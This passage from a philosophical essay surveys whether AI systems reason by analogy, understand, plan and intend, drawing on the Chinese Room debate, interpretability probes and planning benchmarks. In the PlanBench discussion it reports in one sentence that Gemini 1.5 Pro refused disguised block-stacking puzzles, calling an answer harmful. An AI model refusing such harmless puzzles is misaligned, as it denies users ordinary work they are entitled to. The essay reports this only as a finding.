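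The Provider Adapter seems different, since ARC Prize describes it as managing memory, not supplying strategies for the games. The 99.9% score is therefore probably the better measure of what Astra can do in actual use, and the 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the problems people face.

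### Can machines reason by analogy?

Someone who says that computers are "not analogical" may mean that they can't reason by analogy, which is to carry a pattern of relations from one case to another, rather than that they lack analogue representation. The complaint that Deep Blue didn't recognise similar positions is close to this. But by the 1980s there was a counterexample to the claim that no digital machine can reason this way. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine could match the flow of water between two vessels with the flow of heat between two objects. Douglas Hofstadter and others objected that the programmers had done the hard part by describing both cases in terms that were easy to match.

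That objection does not apply to language models in the same way, since nobody prepares each problem for them. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave OpenAI's GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem and compared its answers with those of university students. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most of them, but not on matching stories. One kind used strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, the natural answer for ijk is ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

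GPT-3's training data might have included many puzzles like this. To find out whether it could do more than repeat familiar patterns, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell created new alphabets in 2024 by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of their usual places, or by using symbols instead of letters. Suppose e and m swap places, so that the alphabet begins a, b, c, d, m, f. If fgh changes to fgi, then bcd should change to bcm, not bce. People still did well on these puzzles, but the performance of GPT-3 and two successors, including GPT-4, fell sharply.

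Webb and his colleagues replied that these puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. This is a good reply to the claim that the models could not reason by analogy, but it also implies that the ability was fragile, since people could do the counting without a separate program.

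These experiments used models that are now old. The ARC puzzles provide some newer evidence, because each one is in effect an analogy in which a new grid should change the way the example grids did. On the private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, competition scores rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024, and the best models have since come close to the maximum.

But a solver can get the right grid from the wrong rule. In 2025 Mitchell and another group of colleagues asked models to state their rules for a related set of puzzles. Some models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did and relied more on superficial features. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model can reuse a rule it infers from one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in closely related ones. This is a better test than another set of one-off puzzles because a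 wrong rule that happens to fit one puzzle is less likely to fit several related ones.

The claim that machines can't reason by analogy at all is no longer plausible. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that their analogies depend more than ours on how someone presents the problem, although most of the experiments predate the current models.

### Judging whether a goal is worth pursuing

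Chollet's learner could be very good at acquiring skills without considering whether any of them were worth having. Some philosophers think this account leaves out the most important part of intelligence. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which he thinks computers already do extraordinarily well. Judgement is thought committed to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. Someone with judgement cares about the difference between the world and their picture of it, and will give up the picture if necessary. For example, a navigation program may find the fastest route to the airport, but a driver with judgement would notice that the passenger had burst into tears and ask whether she still wanted to go.

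Sasha Mudd reaches a related conclusion by arguing from Kant against Hume. David Hume held that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning that we can use it to work out how to get what we want but not to set our ultimate goals. If so, intelligence largely consists of finding good means, and a machine could have a great deal of it. Immanuel Kant held that we can also use reason to examine the goals themselves and ask whether we could justify them. On Mudd's Kantian view, a system that only finds means to goals it has been given, however well it does so, lacks something essential to intelligence.

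ARC-AGI-3 does not test for this. Its designers list goal-setting among the abilities it measures, but they fixed the winning condition of every game, so Astra had to find out what the goal was without having to decide whether it was a good one. A language model can write a sensible paragraph about whether a goal is worth pursuing, but Smith would ask whether the model cares about the answer. That question is partly about understanding and partly about purposes.

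The main drawback of Smith's and Mudd's views is that they set a high standard for intelligence. A crow that bends a piece of wire to hook out food seems intelligent, and so does a person absorbed in a crossword, but neither is examining their goals. Smith and Mudd could answer that they mean the intelligence of a mature person, which includes the ability to put aside a crossword when the house is on fire. That is reasonable, but it means that crows and small children lack intelligence too.

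Floridi, who grants AI agency but not intelligence, compares it to a dishwasher, which cleans plates without doing what a person at the sink does. He attributes AI's success partly to people adapting the environment to suit machines, as they do when they lay out a warehouse for robots. This explains Astra's results less well than it explains a dishwasher's, because the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games, although games with fixed rules and turns are still an orderly environment.

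Much of the disagreement between Floridi and Chollet is about the word "intelligence". They could agree on how many actions Astra needed and how it found the rules, and still disagree about whether to call this intelligence, because Floridi reserves the word for something that involves meaning. The old argument about Deep Blue is similar, since both sides know that it won by searching. But the disagreement about analogies is about a fact, namely whether a model can apply a rule to a slightly different puzzle. Whether it would notice that a goal had stopped making sense is also a factual question.

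A defender of step 4 could make it true by defining intelligence to include judgement about ends. But the step would then do little to show that machines are not agents, since crows act and, as far as we know, don't judge their ends either.

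## Does a program understand what it processes?

Floridi denies that language systems are intelligent because they work on the form of texts and not on their meaning. John Searle gave the best-known argument that this difference matters. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could work out that he did not eat it, and supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that it literally understood the story.

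Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. When characters come in, he follows the rules and hands other characters back. The people outside regard the incoming characters as stories and questions, and his as answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running such a program would not make a computer understand Chinese either, since he had done everything the computer would do.

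The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the more general version that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by shape and not by meaning.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Form is not enough, by itself, for content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

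The room is meant to support premise 3. The conclusion is narrower than people often suppose, because Searle thought that brains are machines and that people might one day build another machine with the same powers. But it covers more than hand-written programs, since a person could also work through a language model's arithmetic with a pencil and learn nothing about the text. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, which would take more than 6,000 years at one a second. Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a slow thinker can't cope with a changing world. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding, since meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. Still, the 6,000-year figure is a reason to be wary of strong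 intuitions about what such a room could or couldn't understand.

### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know which character stands for hamburgers. Ned Block and David Cole replied that the result would be more like two minds in one head. If someone asked the man in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the program would produce an answer unrelated to what he had actually eaten. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers prove understanding.

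Searle is right about that, but his inference also fails. He reasons that if the man doesn't understand, no part of him can. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations we need for catching a cricket ball, which few of us could solve ourselves. So the systems reply blocks Searle's proof without showing that the system understands.

Defenders of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a camera and arms. Searle noted that this amounts to admitting that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, handling symbols without knowing that some come from the camera or that some of those he sends out move the arms. Jerry Fodor answered that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link to the world, so the example doesn't show that every link would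 fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. His answer is still good, because whether a symbol refers to hamburgers may depend on how it is connected to them, and not on whether some component knows about the connection. But anyone who gives this answer has given up the claim that the right program is sufficient for understanding.

Suppose instead that a program imitates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. If she understands Chinese, it seems the program should too. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and the man opens and closes the valves. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce thoughts. This argument is weaker than the original, which relied on what Searle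 himself would understand in the room. It relies on a feeling that plumbing can't understand, much as Leibniz relied on his visitor's disappointment in the mill. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light, and decides that light can't be electromagnetic waves.

Other critics imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking exactly as before, and it is hard to say when the words would stop meaning anything. Searle could answer that this depends on what neurons do besides passing on signals. He compared the question to whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis, which has to be settled by experiment. But no one has identified the powers he thinks neurons have, so this answer cannot yet be tested.

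Premise 1 is open to doubt as well. A program printed in a book is purely formal, but a running program is a physical process with effects. In David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are formal and form isn't enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle's reply is that a recipe calls for particular ingredients, while the same program can run on chips, pipes or people. This reply is good if content depends on a special material, but poor if content depends on what causes a state and what the state then does, since chips and pipes could have that in common.

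### Borrowed meaning

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something, which is different from intending to do something. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about hamburgers only because English speakers use it that way. Searle calls this derived intentionality. A cook's thought about a hamburger has original intentionality, because it doesn't need anyone to interpret it. In Searle's view, a computer's states have only derived intentionality, which comes from its programmers and users.

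Dennett rejects the contrast because he thinks all intentionality is derived, in the sense that we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines alike because doing so helps us predict them. Other critics accept that some things have content without an interpreter, but think that things without minds can have it too. A photograph of Turing is of Turing because of how it was made, even if everyone who looks at it takes him for someone else. Their interpretation would be wrong, so content and interpretation aren't the same. But the photograph doesn't understand anything, so content that doesn't depend on an interpreter is at most a part of understanding.

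### A circuit that is both AND and OR

Computer circuits seem to support Searle's view. One such circuit has two input wires and an output wire, and its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
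| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the circuit's output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. If low voltage counts as 1, the same voltages give an output of 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. In *Peirce, Searle, and the Chinese Room Argument*, Brown emphasises that Searle's argument relies on this kind of arbitrariness. Someone who watched the room through a window and didn't recognise Chinese might take the symbols for stock-market formulas and apply them consistently. By the 1990s Searle was claiming that people can give anything a computational interpretation, and that the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor.

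If a typist presses a different key, a computer running WordStar goes into a different state, as the program requires. Nothing comparable is true of the wall, which makes it a bad example. Campero and colleagues count Chalmers and Piccinini among those who think facts about causes, or about what would have happened in other circumstances, can determine which procedure a system is following. Such facts limit which operations the circuit can be said to perform. Even if someone chooses separately for each of the three wires which voltage counts as 1, there are only eight labellings, and these produce eight of the sixteen possible operations on two inputs. The eight exclude "exclusive or", which gives 1 only when exactly one input is 1, but include both AND and OR.

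Suppose an engineer installs the circuit in a lift. One input is high when the doors are shut, the other is high when somebody has pressed a button, and the motor runs when the output is high. We can read the circuit as an AND that makes the lift move when the doors are shut and somebody has called it, or as an OR that keeps the lift still when the doors are open or nobody has called it. These descriptions are equivalent, so it no longer matters which label we choose, and the first input's connection to the doors determines what a high voltage there indicates.

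The example therefore shows that nobody can tell what a circuit's states represent by examining the circuit alone, but not that the user always decides what they represent. A neuron has the same ambiguity, since a scientist could count firing as 0 and silence as 1. Searle can still object that the circuit gets its function from the engineer who chose to connect the wire to the doors. To have content of its own, a machine would need causes or a history that gave it a function, as the engineer did for the lift's circuit.

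### Causes, functions and use

Fred Dretske based content on information. Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anybody notices it, and a state inside a computer can carry information in the same way. But information alone doesn't explain how a state could be in error. If a frog's brain enters a certain state whenever something small and dark goes by, the state carries information about flies and specks of dirt alike, and it is hard to see how the frog could mistake one for the other. Dretske held that genuine content also requires a history of natural selection or learning. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't add and that people add by using them, but his account seems to allow that a machine could have content if it acquired the right history by learning.

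Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn mostly from text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model only detects patterns in what people have written, and that it benefits from their informational connections to the world without having any of its own. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think indirect connections are enough. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that we also know Aristotle only through texts and testimony, and we can still think about him. But Aristotle's readers have met other human beings, and a model trained only on text has no such direct experience of people. Models that also process images are in a somewhat better position.

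*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière add a condition about function. A state must carry information about something, and must have acquired the function of doing so through its history. Ruth Millikan developed this idea. Frogs survived because their eyes, brains and tongues caught flies, so catching flies is that system's function. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has therefore made a mistake.

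It is less clear what a language model's states are for. In the first stage of training, developers select for predicting missing words, and Grindrod argues that this involves only relations among words. A model trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing would probably predict just as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training can select for relations to the world, for example when people rate answers as true or false. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage should determine what the states are for, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because recent gains have come increasingly from later training. If developers reward a model when the software it writes passes its tests, they are selecting for something that depends on what the software does, not only on which word usually comes next.

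Grindrod prefers to apply Millikan's theory to words instead of mental states. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer, and each use gets its meaning from that history, whatever is in the speaker's mind. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used the words, because the history of those words had no effect on its movements. A language model produces a word because of how people have used it, so Grindrod counts the model's output as meaningful. He also borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between producers of a name, who have dealings with the person named and can add to what a community knows about them, and consumers, who only pick up the name. On this view, language models are consumers of every name, as we are of "Aristotle".

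This is a plausible account of why a model's sentences aren't gibberish, but it doesn't show that the model understands them. A recorded announcement that the lift doors are closing also contains English words chosen for what they do for passengers, and the recording doesn't understand them. Grindrod deliberately sets aside questions of intelligence and consciousness.

Perhaps a symbol's meaning comes from its use. On one version of this view, a state means "kiwi" because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless", and language models have plenty of such links. Critics reply that symbols can be linked to one another endlessly without any of them being connected to an actual bird. On a more social version, which draws heavily on Wittgenstein, speakers mean something by taking part in a practice with shared standards of correctness. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses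 the social version to argue against machine meaning. He follows Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as a commitment that others can challenge and the speaker must defend or withdraw. When a person talks to a language model, only the person enforces standards and answers for the consequences, so Fenoglio attributes all the meaning to the person. He says no test of ability could change this, because his question is about a position in a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that position.

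Fenoglio's account works well for promises and testimony, but it is too strict as an account of understanding. A two-year-old who hears that the milk is finished and bursts into tears has understood the sentence, although nobody holds her to any commitments yet.

### Looking inside the models

The man in Searle's room knows which characters follow which, but he knows nothing about restaurants. Researchers can partly check whether a trained network is limited in the same way. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was right about 98% of the time. Because a probe can detect information that a model never uses, they also altered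 the activity to match a board on which one piece had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered Austin, and they found activity corresponding to Texas at an intermediate stage. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. A lookup table like Block's would have no intermediate stage to alter.

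A model's own statements about whether it understands are poor evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then said it didn't truly understand meaning when asked about Searle. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested such reports more directly in 2025 by injecting the activity for a known concept into a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about a fifth of the time. Fenoglio accepts Lindsey's finding of a limited and highly unreliable kind of introspective awareness. His objection, which depends on his theory of meaning, is that a causal link between a state and a report doesn't make the report a commitment.

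Some doubts about whether programs understand don't depend on a theory of meaning. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted the planets' positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on them, the results didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of data to another. They also found that an Othello model often reconstructed the wrong board, but one that allowed the same legal next moves. The models had apparently kept the information they needed for prediction and lost much of the rest.

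So at least some models represent more of their subject than the man in the room does, though their representations can be patchy. This would not change Searle's mind, because he would regard activity that varies with the board as one more formal state that needs an interpreter. On Millikan's account, by contrast, that activity could be about the board if training selected it for keeping track of the pieces. We can find out by experiment whether a model has suitable internal states, but we need a theory of content to say whether having them amounts to understanding.

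### Cappelen and Dever's defence

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that systems such as ChatGPT really do understand, believe, want and intend. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering a question or suggesting a restaurant, rather than from circuits or a theory of mind. They then argue that answering questions is evidence of knowledge, that knowing something involves believing it, and that acting involves intending. They respond to the complaint that a model is just predicting tokens by arguing that a true low-level description doesn't rule out a true higher-level one. In earlier work, which Grindrod cites, they pointed out that inspecting a system's insides may not settle whether it means anything, since meaning may depend partly on the system's surroundings.

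The everyday observations are the weak point, because a critic can say that ChatGPT answers questions only in the sense that a cash machine answers a customer who wants to know her balance. Cappelen and Dever deny that it is loose talk to say ChatGPT answers questions. One of their reasons, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even perfect consistency might only make an illusion more convincing.

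Sceptics are right that a lasting impression of understanding proves little. But Cappelen and Dever can also point to the variety of a model's successes, which a cash machine lacks. Their argument makes it reasonable to ask sceptics which further condition a model fails to meet, and why people must meet it, but it doesn't show that no such condition exists.

### Acting without understanding

Even if Searle is right that no program understands anything, it doesn't follow that no program acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which Searle, inside the robot, works through his notebooks without knowing that the robot is smashing much of Tokyo. He isn't guilty, because he isn't the agent. His ignorance of Chinese doesn't help us decide whether the robot is the agent or whether there is no agent and the destruction is more like that of an earthquake.

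If Chai and Railton's sponge larva is an agent, then agency doesn't require understanding in Searle's sense. The larva must register light in some way to swim towards it, but that is far less than knowing what a word means. To exclude machines, a critic would have to set a higher standard for agency, which would also exclude the larva and probably many animals.

Some acts, such as promising and lying, do require understanding what the words mean, and Keshet's conditions for responsibility include states that mean something to the agent itself. A crow can steal a sandwich without meeting any of these conditions. A program that books a flight is harder to classify. It needs states that track dates and prices, but whether it must also know what a flight is depends on whether we think it has bought a ticket or only changed an entry in an airline's database.

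## Do machines plan, and is planning the same as intending?

Booking a trip with two flights takes planning, because a program has to check that they connect before it pays for either. Step 5 of the argument says that programs don't plan. This is easier to test than most claims about machines, because AI researchers have an exact definition of a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G and a function γ. The function gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and it has no value where the action is impossible. A plan is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. It is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes, so that each new state sₜ is γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), and if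 the last state sₙ belongs to G.

Planning means choosing the early steps of a plan by representing the later steps or their outcomes. A system can therefore produce a valid plan without planning, for example by copying one.

### Restacking three blocks

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack the block it is holding on another, or unstack a block from another. It can hold only one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Researchers call this kind of puzzle Blocksworld.

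A program can solve it by working outwards from the start. Only two first actions are possible, unstacking C or picking up B. A hand that holds C can put it on the table, on B or back on A, and a hand that holds B can put it back on the table or on C. The program records each new state, ignores any it has already seen, and continues until it reaches the goal. There are only 22 states, and the shortest plan has six actions:

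1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A program that handled the two halves of the goal separately would have to undo its first step, whichever half it started with. If it put A on B first, it would have to take A off again to move B. If it put B on C first, A would be at the bottom of the pile.

Ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways, not counting those in which the hand is holding something. Planning programs therefore use estimates to decide which states to explore first. One common estimate is calculated as if actions never undid anything, so when the hand picks up B, B still counts as being on the table. Distances to the goal are much easier to calculate in this simplified world. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared an estimate of this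 kind with the true length of the shortest plan in three types of puzzle. The order of the puzzles was nearly the same by either measure, with an average correlation of 0.93 out of a possible 1.

By the usual definition, programs have planned for more than fifty years. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published a planning program called STRIPS in 1971. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the development from STRIPS to PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks, and to fast general planners such as Fast Downward. These programs choose the plan, as Deep Blue chose its moves, though a defender of step 5 might say that people do the planning because they normally write the descriptions of the states and actions.

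### Language models and unfamiliar words

It is less clear whether a language model plans, because nobody writes a search procedure into it. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University created a set of tests called PlanBench in 2022 to find out. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model they tested, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of 600 problems with three to five blocks.

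The group also replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, so that picking up a block became "attack" and unstacking one became "feast". The problems were otherwise the same, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of them. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused, on the grounds that an answer would be harmful.) Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. This was good evidence that the models depended on having seen similar text, since the names of the actions shouldn't affect a planner's success.

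OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to generate long reasoning before it answers, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 37.3% when the new names were random strings. It solved about 24% of the problems with six to twenty blocks and familiar words. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems, in about a quarter of a second each.

Later models have done better on planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more than the best of three leading planning programs.

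| System | Problems | Solved with familiar names | Solved with replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 600 small Blocksworld | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | 360 in eight domains | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 in eight domains | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Best planning program | 360 in eight domains | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified a puzzle, such as Blocksworld, despite the random names. In four of the domains it never did, yet the number of problems the model solved there fell only from 141 to 134. Familiar words still help many models. When Debnath and colleagues replaced more and more of the names in the same 40 problems, the success rate of an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Recent models also differ widely. On PlanBench's disguised blocks problems, La Malfa and colleagues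 report 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4, although they used another language model to grade the answers. Even the best language models need vastly more computation than a planning program, but the claim that they can't produce valid plans for unfamiliar problems is out of date.

A machine may produce a valid plan without looking far ahead. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method happens to give the shortest plan for the three-block problem, but it doesn't require comparing alternatives.

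Plan length is a better test. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro problems in which each tower contained one block needed for the goal. It solved about 58% of them and found a shortest plan for 21%. When each tower contained two needed blocks, so that moving one could get in the way of the other, it solved a similar share but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans in the harder version were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect precision described in the paper's summary. They suggest that the model has learned a good routine but uses a worse one when the parts of a problem interact. Even the routine requires the model to track where each block will be after many moves, which a recipe alone doesn't do.

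Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found signs of two separate abilities in open models with up to 27 billion weights. The first is working out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The second is working out whether a state can be reached, or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point. In the best-fitting statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so being good at one does not make up for being bad at the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. This may help to explain why o1-preview recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54%.

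### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models can't plan. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to generate less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

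Critics soon found problems with the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river puzzle, for example, six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. Fifteen discs require 32,767 moves, but each is trivial to choose, whereas a much shorter Blocksworld plan can involve harder choices. In a preliminary test, several models wrote a program that printed the correct moves for fifteen discs. The models had probably seen this textbook exercise in training, which weakens the evidence.

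The limit on output explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not why failures begin at smaller sizes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports a sharp decline beyond about eight discs, and eight discs need only 255 moves, which fit easily into the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. However, every move in the list must be correct, so a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete all 1,023 moves for ten discs only about 36% of the time.

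Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. They count this against the models' reasoning, and it is a weakness. But a model that already has the algorithm doesn't need to find a plan, so it must be failing to carry one out. The study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact routines, but much weaker evidence about whether they could plan.

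### Plans inside networks

A model's written reasoning often looks like planning, but it may not describe how the model reaches its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested this with small models that learned to find the shortest path through a maze. Their training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct steps. Extra text can therefore improve a model's answers even when it doesn't record a search for them.

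Anthropic's researchers looked for a plan in the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that activity for "rabbit" and for "habit", another possible rhyme, was present before the model wrote the first word of that line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" didn't rhyme.

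The intervention is stronger evidence than the early activity of "rabbit" alone, because it changed the words that came before the rhyme. The model was therefore using a representation of a later word to choose earlier ones. This is planning by the usual definition, though only a few words ahead. Anthropic also said that its method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, so we cannot assume that every answer involves a plan like this one.

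Work on the puzzle game Sokoban gives evidence of longer plans. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given the rules or a search procedure. They trained probes that could predict, from the network's activity, which way the player would later move onto each square and which way a box would later leave it. The planned routes grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and they improved if the network had extra time before its first move.

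Bush and colleagues then changed the network's activity to represent a different route, and in many test levels the network took that route even when it was longer. As with the Othello model, the probes alone could not have shown that the network used the information. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a probe was right 66% of the time about whether a proposed answer was valid, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50% of the time. The models apparently contained some information that they did not use in their answers.

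### Tasks that take people hours

AI agents now complete tasks that would take a person many hours, but this does not by itself show that they plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task models can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))), where β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

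The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. By definition, a model fails about half the tasks whose length equals its horizon, so nobody can rely on it for tasks that long.

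A long task doesn't necessarily require a long plan. Copying out ten thousand addresses takes days but no foresight, and a programmer can spend a week repairing faults one at a time, with each failed test showing what to do next. A chess puzzle may take only five minutes but require looking eight moves ahead. Long tasks are better evidence of planning when an early choice can ruin later work, as when a programmer chooses how to store data that fifty later pieces of code will use. METR's tasks probably include some choices like this, but the time horizon doesn't distinguish the tasks that do from those that don't. To find out whether a model looked ahead, researchers would have to change something that matters only later in the task and see whether the model's early choices changed too.

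### Bratman's account of intention

Even if machines plan, they may not intend to carry out their plans. A novelist can plan a perfect bank robbery without intending to rob anyone, and a navigation program can compare three routes for a driver who then decides to stay at home.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives the best-known account of the difference. Suppose that on Monday Ana decides to take the nine o'clock train to Porto on Friday. Her decision means she now has to work out how to get to the station. When the dentist offers her an appointment on Friday at ten, she rules it out without weighing it against the trip. She doesn't keep reconsidering the trip, although she would if she heard about a rail strike. On Friday, unless something has changed, she goes. Bratman holds that an intention is a commitment that plays these roles. A desire is different,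 because Ana can rationally want both to go to Porto and to spend Friday at home, but she can't rationally intend to do both. People need such commitments because their time to think is limited and because others need to know what they will do.

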